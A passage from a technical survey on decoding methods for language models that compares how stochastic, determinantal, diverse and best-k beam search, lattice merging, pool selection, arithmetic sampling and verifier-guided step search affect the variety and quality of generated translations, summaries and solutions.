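Kool and colleagues compared methods on 3,003 English–French sentences, generating 5, 10 or 20 translations of each. At the same level of variety, stochastic beam search had higher average and best BLEU scores than diverse beam search. At temperatures below 0.5, the best translation from stochastic beam search was about as good as the best from ordinary beam search.

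Lowering the temperature to avoid bad translations also makes less common readings rarer. At temperature 1, the expected BLEU score of a random translation from their model was below 10. They therefore estimated average scores only at temperatures of 0.5 and below, and compared lists at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.8. In the pronoun example, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of "It", the less common reading, from 0.35 to 0.22.

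Stochastic beam search runs the model about as often as drawing B ordinary samples. Its outputs can also be used to estimate averages if each text is weighted to correct for drawing without replacement. In a test on three sentences at temperatures below 0.5, these estimates of the average BLEU score and the entropy varied less than estimates from the same number of ordinary samples. At a temperature of 0.5, they varied about as much.

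Sampling without replacement only requires the texts to differ as strings. If a model gives most of its probability to "We will meet in front of the bank" with various punctuation marks, a correct sample will contain several of these versions.

### Scoring the beam as a set

Stochastic beam search changes how texts earn a place but still scores them separately. Determinantal beam search scores the whole set at once, using the matrix described earlier. Meister and colleagues add a similarity matrix with weight w to the matrix of probabilities. For two texts with probabilities p and q and a similarity of s, the value of the pair is

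(p + w)(q + w) − (w × s)²

Two texts that resemble each other lower the value of the pair, so a less probable but different text can replace one of them.

The similarity measure counts pairs of words that occur in the same order in both texts. The words needn't be adjacent, but a pair counts for less when its words are further apart. The result is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair's position in the sentence doesn't matter, so adding "Then" at the start doesn't hide the repetition that follows.

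The pronoun example can be extended to four prefixes, shown here with their probabilities: "He is big" (0.3575), "He is large" (0.2925), "It is big" (0.1925) and "It is large" (0.1575). "He is big" shares one word pair with "He is large" and one with "It is big". With the settings for German–English translation, both similarities are 0.4975, so changing the adjective counts as much as changing the pronoun. "He is big" and "It is large" share no word pair, so their similarity is 0.

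With a beam of two and a small w, the search keeps the two "He" texts, which are the most probable. It chooses "He is big" and "It is large" only when w exceeds 0.79. If a longer text before these words had made all four prefixes twenty times less probable, a w of 0.04 would be enough. A fixed w therefore has a stronger effect as texts get longer and their probabilities shrink. This doesn't help to keep different openings, because the search may already have discarded the alternative by the time similarity has much effect.

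Finding the best set exactly takes too long, so the search chooses its members one at a time. This requires operations proportional to B³ times the vocabulary size. For B = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this is roughly 20 to 30 times the work of sorting the extensions, plus the time to compare strings. Meister and colleagues expect the increase to be moderate in practice because beams are usually small. String comparisons can also run in parallel, whereas diverse beam search has to process its groups in order.

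The next table compares the methods at list size 20, using each method's most varied lists whose median BLEU score was within about a point of the best. Variety is the number of different word sequences divided by the total number, averaged over sequences of one to four words.

| Method | German–English, median BLEU | German–English, variety | English–French, median BLEU | English–French, variety |
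|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search, adjusted temperature | 26.15 | 0.16 | 23.29 | 0.16 |
| Diverse beam search | 26.52 | 0.16 | 24.26 | 0.15 |
| Stochastic beam search | 25.95 | 0.16 | 23.08 | 0.18 |
| Determinantal beam search | 26.24 | 0.19 | 23.29 | 0.18 |

Determinantal beam search does best in German–English and as well as stochastic beam search in English–French. The differences are small, and Meister and colleagues tuned two settings of their similarity measure on separate sentences but did no comparable tuning for the other methods. Surprisingly, changing the temperature of ordinary beam search gives as much variety in German–English as diverse or stochastic beam search does.

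For the sentence about telling the truth, determinantal beam search returned five different translations, including "But telling the truth isn't a crime." and "However, telling the truth is not a crime." All five have the same meaning, which is correct for this sentence, so a higher variety score doesn't show that a method would find a second meaning in an ambiguous sentence.

### Merging hypotheses that continue in the same way

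A search can make near-duplicates take up less room by merging them. When two prefixes are similar enough, the search treats them as one and continues from there, but stores both ways of reaching that point. The result is a lattice, a network of words in which every path from start to end is a text.

In the pronoun example, later probabilities are the same after every prefix, so merging loses nothing, and even "He" and "It" can lead into the same continuation. A lattice of 14 words (two pronouns and two wordings for each of six choices) holds all 128 texts, so the search doesn't have to discard any text to make room for another.

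The conditions for a lossless merge almost never hold for real models, so *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* uses an approximation. It merges two prefixes if their last few tokens are identical and their lengths are similar. The model then computes probabilities for only one of the two, and the lattice attaches the same continuations to both. For example, one summary may begin by calling a Cardiff firm a recycling company, and another by calling it a waste management company. If both prefixes end in "company has gone into", they can share everything that follows.

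The researchers checked 1,000 merges by continuing both prefixes greedily. When a merge required four matching tokens, the next four tokens were identical in 71.2% of cases. With a more aggressive version, which also merges the matching words before the meeting point, they were identical in 62.5%. The model would therefore have continued the two prefixes differently in 28.8% of merges with the first version and 37.5% with the second.

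Some of the resulting texts are wrong, such as one containing "GPs, nurses and nurses should". The rule could also join a prefix to a continuation that suits a different prefix. If one prefix is "We met at the bank and then we all" and another is "We met at the bench and then we all", the lattice could attach "withdrew some money" to both because their last four words match.

The table shows results for news summaries. The second row is for the search described earlier, which explores promising prefixes in any order and completes each one greedily. The last two rows are for the same search with merging added.

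| Method | Texts | Different two-word sequences | Best ROUGE-2 | Average ROUGE-2 | Grammar errors per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 20 | 61 | 26.3 | 17.7 | 0.3 |
| New search order, no merging | 30 | 167 | 30.1 | 15.6 | 0.4 |
| With merging | 7,758 | 239 | 35.8 | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| With aggressive merging | 95,744 | 274 | 36.8 | 13.2 | 1.4 |

Merging multiplies the number of texts by about 260 but the number of two-word sequences by only 1.4, because most of the new texts recombine existing pieces. The rise in the best score is also less impressive than it looks, since the best of thousands of texts will usually beat the best of 30. A lattice is still a good way to store near-duplicates because, as in Huang's packed forest, small choices no longer use up the space for larger ones.

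Translation leaves less room for mistakes. In French–English translation, aggressive merging lowered the best BLEU score from 64.6 to 56.8 and the average from 25.3 to 16.9. Ordinary beam search averaged 38.1.

### Returning to discarded prefixes

Best-k search, from Xu and colleagues, keeps unused prefixes on a waiting list instead of discarding them. In each round, it takes the k best prefixes from the list, whatever their length, extends them and adds the extensions to the list. It could therefore return to the opening that led to a question about Intel.

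Searching in this way can easily fail to finish anything. Adding a token never raises a text's total score, so short prefixes stay ahead of long ones and the search keeps going back to them. When Xu and colleagues ranked prefixes by total log-probability, at least 79.5% of summaries had no finished candidate within the computing budget. They therefore rank by average log-probability per token, or by the log-probability of the last token alone. They also subtract a penalty for time spent waiting:

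penalty = κ × √(number of rounds since the search found the prefix)

With κ = 0.1, a prefix found four rounds ago loses 0.2 and one found in the last round loses 0.1. The search still does some pruning, by ignoring any token with a probability below 0.05 and limiting the waiting list to 500 prefixes.

Keeping a prefix doesn't guarantee that the search will return to it. Best-k search with k = 4 would keep on its waiting list the "It" text that a beam of width 4 discarded in the example of a search error. But this prefix has an average log-probability of −0.707, which is lower than even the −0.703 of the "He" text with the alternative wording throughout. So the search would extend at least 60 "He" prefixes before returning to "It", even without the waiting penalty. Ordinary beam search needs only 16 more extensions to finish.

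Ranking by the last token has the opposite effect. In this example, every token after "It" has a probability of 1, so the text beginning with "It" ranks first from the second token onward. Its improbable opening no longer counts against it. This may explain why Xu and colleagues generally found more variety and lower quality with this ranking, since it also stops penalizing bad openings for their low probability.

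Generating a summary took 0.7 seconds with ordinary beam search of width 10, and 1.2 or 1.8 seconds with best-k search, depending on k. The original method, which extends one prefix at a time, took 13.7 seconds.

### How much quality a stronger penalty costs

Xu and colleagues also translated English into German with each search, then reranked the candidates with a model that estimates translation quality. The variety column shows distinct-n as a percentage.

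| Search | Candidates | Variety | BLEU | BLEU after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 10 | 15.4 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Diverse beam search, 5 groups | 10 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 27.8 |
| Diverse beam search, 10 groups | 10 | 24.6 | 20.8 | 22.9 |
| Best-k search, average log-probability | 35 | 19.6 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| Best-k search, last token only | 33 | 20.5 | 26.1 | 31.1 |

Moving from ordinary beam search to ten groups raised variety by 9 points but lowered BLEU by almost 10. Reranking recovered only 2 of those BLEU points. Best-k search with average log-probability avoided most of this loss. After reranking, it led ordinary beam search by 1 point, but this lead is hard to interpret because best-k search gave the reranker more than three times as many candidates. In English–French, best-k search scored 39.0 after reranking, slightly less than the 39.6 that ordinary beam search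 scored without reranking.

For news summaries, using ten groups lowered the oracle score, which counts only the best summary on each list, from 36.6 to 35.6. A measure of how closely the summaries as a whole resemble human ones fell much further, from 98.0 to 22.3.

A wider beam doesn't remove this trade-off. In the lattice paper, increasing the beam width of diverse beam search from 16 to 128 made the summaries more varied but substantially worse.

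### Different strings or different meanings

The methods differ in what has to be different, which in turn affects how they fail.

| Method | What the search favours or requires | How near-duplicates can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling penalty | Extensions of different prefixes | The prefixes are already near-duplicates |
| Diverse beam search with Hamming penalty | Different tokens at the same position | One extra word shifts the rest |
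| Stochastic beam search | Different strings, drawn by probability | The model favours many similar strings |
| Determinantal beam search | Few word pairs in common | Paraphrases use different words |
| Merging in a lattice | Different paths through the lattice | Paths recombine the same pieces |
| Best-k search | Different strings, including postponed ones | Variants of one text stay ahead |

None of these versions checks whether two texts differ in meaning. In principle, the similarity matrix in determinantal beam search could also include similarity in meaning. Meister and colleagues mention a different approach (Weir and colleagues, 2020), which conditions hypotheses on separate representations of meaning before the search generates the words.

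A measure of meaning would still have to compare unfinished texts. "We will meet in front of the" is the same whether the sentence ends in "bank" or "bench", so comparing prefixes could not distinguish the two readings before the last noun. A strong penalty at earlier steps would produce different openings, but all of them could still end in "bank".

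## Repetition when models sample instead of searching

Chat assistants usually sample, so the pruning in beam search can't explain why their answers to the same question are often alike. The main reason is that a model may give most of its probability to a few ideas. A form of beam search has also returned in programs that solve problems step by step, along with its pruning problem.

### Where beam search is still in use

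Researchers still use beam search for translation, including with large language models, as in the 2025 and 2026 papers described earlier. They also use it to write database queries and recommend products, and Wu and colleagues used it in experiments to predict robot video. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, still lists a beam search module.

General-purpose language models more commonly use sampling. Wang and colleagues describe temperature sampling as one of the most commonly used methods, and add that greedy decoding remains widespread, for example in Google's report on its Gemini models. *Why beam search died for LLMs*, an unsigned blog post, says that beam search is rarely the default for conversation, but this claim is based on the commercial services the writer has used, so it is weak evidence about any particular product. Still, there is little reason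 to blame pruning for a chat system's repetitive answers unless you know that the system runs beam search.

Beam search works with chat models. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024), in *Creative Beam Search*, used diverse beam search to generate candidates from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then asked the model which of the top four was the most creative. In 217 comparisons, 31 students preferred the model's choice 45% of the time and an ordinary sample 29% of the time. In the remaining 26%, they found the two too similar to choose between.

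The students' preference came from cases where the model picked a candidate the search had not ranked first (34% of all comparisons against 18%). When it picked the top-ranked candidate, the students split evenly, at 11% each. Choosing from the list therefore seems to have mattered more than the search that produced it.

### Why independent samples are often alike

When a program draws several samples, each is independent of the others, so two can contain the same idea by chance. Suppose a model gives each of ten good answers to a question a probability of 0.1. Ten samples then contain 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, different answers on average, so even a model that favors none of the answers leaves out about a third of them.

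When a model strongly favors one answer, its samples leave out far more of the others. If one answer has a probability of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, ten samples contain only 1.9 different answers on average. The samples may still be ten different strings, because each answer can be worded in many ways. Raising the temperature helps, but *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* points out that this doesn't involve comparing one output with another.

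Pruning can remove a reading even when the model gives it a substantial probability, as in the pronoun example. If a reading is missing from a large set of samples, the model usually gives it little probability. More samples help, but slowly, since a reading with a probability of 0.01 appears once in 100 samples on average.

Top-p sampling is a partial exception because it also discards tokens. If "He" has a probability of 0.92 and "It" has 0.08, sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only "He" and never produces "It".

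### Similar answers within and across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much chat models repeat themselves, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times, with a temperature of 1 and p = 0.9, and the study compared the answers' embeddings. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Answers paired at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

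Answers to one request share a topic, which raises their similarity even if the ideas differ, so these numbers don't mean that 79% of the answers were near-duplicates. Jiang and colleagues say that the random pairs only indicate the scale. Setting p to 0.9 also removes some of the less common openings.

They also tried min-p sampling, a less restrictive method that keeps every token at least a set fraction as probable as the most probable token. With a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2, fewer answers were almost identical, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

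Their examples show more clearly what the models repeat. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave 1,250 answers that formed two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". (The plot reduces each embedding to two numbers, so it may hide smaller groups.)

Different models' outputs also resembled each other, with average pairwise similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page. Asking several models is therefore not a reliable way to get different ideas. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but they couldn't test this because the companies don't publish the details.

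The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. More recently, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers from 38 models and found that every model's answers stayed close in meaning, though some models varied more than others.

Post-training, which turns a language model into an assistant, may narrow the distribution. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* says that models trained with reinforcement learning are especially prone to this, but doesn't compare a model before and after such training.

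Reward models, which score answers during training, may be one cause of this repetition. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each example and found that reward models matched these ratings less well when the answers were about equally good but individual tastes differed. If a reward model consistently scores one of several equally good answers higher, training will make the language model more likely to give that answer.

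### Choosing a varied set from a pool of samples

One remedy is to draw many samples and keep a few that differ. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* does this with a determinantal point process, a way of drawing sets in which similar items rarely appear together.

1. Draw a pool of N finished texts from the model, between 100 and 400 in the main experiments.
2. Compute an embedding of each text and scale it to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
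3. Give each text a quality κ = P(text)^(1/T) and multiply its embedding by √κ.
4. Choose K texts whose embeddings span a large volume.

The last step has a random version, in which a set's chance of selection is proportional to the squared volume, and a greedy version, which adds one text at a time to make the volume as large as possible. The random version also divides each text's quality by its probability of entering the pool, to correct for the sampling settings. For two texts with qualities κ₁ and κ₂ and embedding similarity c, the squared volume is

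κ₁ × κ₂ × (1 − c²)

Suppose a model can produce only three translations of the sentence about meeting in front of the "Bank". "We will meet in front of the bank" has a probability of 0.5, the same sentence with "shall" has 0.4, and the version with "bench" has 0.1. The two "bank" sentences have a similarity of 0.98, and the other pairs have 0.85. With T = 1, the pair of "bank" sentences scores 0.0079, and the two pairs that include "bench" score 0.0139 and 0.0111. A pair chosen at random in proportion to these scores therefore covers both meanings 76% of the time, compared with 18% for two independent samples.

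T controls how much a text's probability affects its quality. If one text is 22,000 times as probable as another, T = 500 reduces the ratio of their qualities to 1.02. The greedy version needs a high T because it would otherwise choose near-copies of the most probable text.

For the random version, the paper proves that the difference from an ideal choice among all possible texts shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the pool size N grows. The pools in the experiments were often too small for this guarantee to be of much use. On open-ended text and school mathematics, when T was not 1, a few texts usually had nearly all the weight.

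### How well selection works

The main experiments used the language model Gemma 2 9B. For open-ended text, each method generated ten continuations of each of 50 web passages. In the table, variety in meaning is the logarithm of the squared volume that the embeddings span, before any weighting by quality. It is 0 when the embeddings are all perpendicular to each other and falls as they become more alike.

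| Method | Average log-probability | Variety in meaning | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse beam search, 10 groups | −15.0 | −15.1 | 0.58 |
| Determinantal beam search | −161.8 | −5.2 | 0.87 |
| Independent samples, temperature 0.6 | −39.6 | −8.4 | 0.83 |
| Random choice from a pool | −33.6 | −6.4 | 0.85 |
| Greedy choice from a pool | −34.4 | −4.4 | 0.89 |

Diverse beam search returned the least varied texts by both measures, even with a fairly strong penalty of 1. Determinantal beam search produced varied texts, but the model assigned them extremely low probabilities. Choosing from a pool gave more varied and more probable texts than independent sampling. Log-probability is a limited measure of quality, though, since a bland continuation can score well.

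One passage was about the Rolling Stones' dispute with their former manager Allen Klein. Ordinary samples mostly discussed the dispute, while the chosen set also covered concert venues, a live album and the band's early record contract.

A simpler method provides much of this benefit without the determinant. It divides the pool into ten clusters by embedding and takes the most probable text from each. At a log-probability of about −40, independent samples scored −8.45 for variety in meaning. Clustering raised the score to −4.70 and greedy selection raised it to −2.36. Stochastic beam search, which only prevents exact repeats, reached −7.96.

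The gains were smaller on tasks with correct answers. The next table covers 100 ambiguous database questions from AMBROSIA, with three queries for each, and 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with ten solutions for each. Each method is shown at its best setting for each task.

| Method | Valid readings found | Queries that were valid | Problems with a correct solution | Different final answers per problem |
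|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 23.3% | 39.4% | 92.5% | 1.54 |
| Stochastic beam search | 23.5% | 39.2% | 93.8% | 2.91 |
| Determinantal beam search | 22.7% | 41.7% | 82.0% | 1.30 |
| One text from each cluster | 24.0% | 36.4% | 90.5% | 1.52 |
| Random choice from a pool | 24.4% | 37.5% | 91.5% | 1.70 |
| Greedy choice from a pool | 25.1% | 32.2% | 91.5% | 1.75 |

On the database questions, greedy selection found 1.8 percentage points more of the valid readings than independent samples did, but more of its queries were wrong. The main obstacle was that the pool of samples lacked most of the valid readings. At a temperature of 1, a pool of 25 samples contained 31.1% of them, and a pool of 200 contained only 38.4%, which suggests that the model gives many valid readings almost no probability.

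On the mathematics problems, selection made the solutions more varied but slightly less likely to include a correct one. Stochastic beam search did best, but its lead over independent samples was only 1.3 points on 50 problems. Beam search with the right kind of randomness can therefore give more variety than sampling.

To see how solutions to the same mathematics problem differed, the researchers classified them in pairs. Among independent samples, 79% of pairs reached the same answer by the same arithmetic and differed only in wording. Greedy selection reduced this to 58%, almost entirely by including more solutions with different final answers, even though most problems have only one right answer. Another language model did part of the classification, and it often labelled pairs as differing only in wording when a simple comparison of the arithmetic found different calculations. Both percentages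 may therefore be too high.

The embeddings explain part of the disappointing result. The researchers edited solutions either by changing the final answer or by making superficial changes, such as replacing "So" with "Therefore". Changing the answer moved the embedding further than the superficial changes did in only 5% of comparisons. A method that keeps embeddings apart will therefore mostly keep wordings apart, which is also the weakness of distinct-n. When the researchers added each solution's final answer to its embedding, the share of problems with a correct solution rose to 97.5%, close to the 98.7% that a perfect choice from the pool would reach. This works only when a program can extract a short final answer.

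Selection helped more on harder mathematics. On 100 problems from MATH-500, greedy selection raised the share with a correct solution from 73.5% to 77.7%. The gain was 5 to 9 points at the three highest difficulty levels and about 1 point or less at the two lowest. Varied captions likewise helped most with complex photos. Taking one solution from each cluster reached 76.3%, so selecting by determinant again did only a little better than simple clustering.

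Minimum Bayes risk decoding also starts from a pool, but scores each text by its average similarity to the others, on the theory that a typical sample is a safe choice. Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that the highest-scoring translations were often near-duplicates, since texts that are all close to the centre of the pool are close to each other. Their diverse version chooses a set of k texts with the highest value of

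(sum of each text's average similarity to the pool) − (λ/k) × (sum of similarities between the chosen texts)

With 128 samples per sentence, it gave more varied translations than diverse beam search or ordinary sampling at the same average BLEU. It took roughly two to four times as long as diverse beam search with four outputs.

### Spacing samples evenly

Arithmetic sampling makes samples differ without drawing a large pool. It gives each possible text a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with length equal to the text's probability. To draw K texts, it picks a random starting point, places K points 1/K apart, wrapping around to 0 after 1, and takes the text whose segment each point lands in. Each point is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, so each text, taken alone, is an ordinary sample from the model.

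In the pronoun example, the "He" texts take up the line from 0 to 0.65, and the "It" texts take up the remaining 0.35. Four points spaced 0.25 apart must include at least one in the "It" stretch, while four independent samples include an "It" text only 82% of the time.

The order of the tokens matters because two points can land on different tokens that mean the same thing. Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, gives the example of a small model asked to name a day when people call home. Three evenly spaced points produced "Christmas", "christmas" and "Halloween". Sato's method, DAST, first reorders the vocabulary so that tokens with similar embeddings are next to each other. The answers then began with "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother". Reordering takes at most a few minutes per model, and the sampling adds about two millionths of a second per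 token.

Sato tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on ProtoQA, a set of questions such as what people do before leaving for work. A model gives three answers and earns points for each based on how many of 100 people gave the same answer, with no points for repeats. Arithmetic sampling, with or without reordering, covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more than independent sampling. Reordering added at most 0.33 points, and its gain exceeded the statistical uncertainty for only two of the four models.

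The title's claim of no trade-off is true in the sense that each sample keeps its original distribution, but this also means the method can't make a reading more common than the model makes it. If a reading has a probability of 0.02 and occupies one stretch of the line, ten evenly spaced samples have a 20% chance of including it, compared with 18% for ten independent samples. Even spacing reduces the effect of chance in sampling, but it doesn't broaden a narrow distribution.

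### Beam search over reasoning steps

Beam search over whole reasoning steps, mentioned earlier, usually relies on a verifier, a model trained to judge partial solutions. As *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the method, the program generates a number of partial solutions, say 16, and keeps the best few, say 4. It then samples four possible next steps for each and repeats until the solutions are complete. Ordinary beam search has the same form, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, with the model's own probability in place of the verifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that combines the two:

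score = sum of the log-probabilities of the steps + λ × the verifier's score

Once beam search drops every candidate with a particular opening, it can't recover that opening. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a problem in which beam search misses the best solution because it discards every candidate with the right first token by the halfway point. This happens at any beam width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), where H is the number of steps, so with 40 steps even a width of 524,288 is too small.

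*Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) observes that sampled steps often have equivalent meanings, but the search treats them as separate and so explores the same line of reasoning several times. The paper proposes merging steps whose embeddings are close.

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the finished solutions differed, using 1 minus the average overlap between pairs. Overlap is based on the longest sequence of words that both solutions contain in the same order. They compared two kinds of beam search, one guided by a score for whether each step is correct and the other by a score for the predicted chance of reaching the right answer. They also tested their own method, which builds each solution independently. It samples a next step and accepts it with a probability based on both scores. If it rejects the step, it samples another,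 up to five times.

| Method | Difference, MATH | Difference, OlympiadBench | At least one correct, MATH | At least one correct, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 0.487 | 0.551 | 80% | 46% |
| Beam search, correctness of steps | 0.147 | 0.177 | 78% | 43% |
| Beam search, predicted success | 0.140 | 0.168 | 82% | 46% |
| Independent solutions guided by both scores | 0.284 | 0.436 | 85% | 52% |

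Beam search solutions were far more alike than independent samples on both sets of problems. Shared early steps would produce this, but the measure covers whole solutions, so it doesn't show how many opening steps they had in common. Guidance alone also reduced variety, since solutions built independently with guidance differed less than ordinary samples. The last two columns come from 100 problems per set, so a gap of two or three points is only two or three problems.

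Low variety is most harmful when the verifier is wrong. In one example, the search guided by correctness kept listing terms of a sequence, because each new line was correct, and never began the proof. Across five question sets, this kind of beam search answered 46.0% of questions correctly, slightly less than a single sample (47.9%). When Fadeeva and colleagues gave beam search both scores and took a majority vote over its solutions, it reached 60.8%. Their method reached 61.9% or 63.1%, depending on how strong the guidance was. So most of the improvement came from better scoring and voting, and building the solutions independently added at most about two points.

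Diverse verifier tree search preserves different openings by dividing the search into independent subtrees. As *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) describes, the method keeps the best-scoring step within each subtree, samples several continuations of that step, and repeats. A solution competes only with others from its own subtree, much as hypotheses in diverse beam search compete only within their group.

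According to *ETS* (2025), this is more accurate than ordinary beam search when the beam is wide. It also uses more memory, because solutions in separate subtrees can't share stored results for their early steps. The extra memory use is indirect evidence that solutions in an ordinary beam do share early steps.

In *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025), smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B did better when the same budget went to more subtrees with fewer continuations each. The paper attributes the improvement to fewer of the formatting errors that had prevented the program from reading the final answer, so better results with more subtrees don't always come from more varied reasoning.

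Separate subtrees can also begin with the same idea, because their first steps are ordinary samples. If a model starts with one approach 90% of the time, four subtrees will all use it 66% of the time. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) proposes a more direct method, which selects steps one at a time and scores each for its quality and its difference from those already selected.
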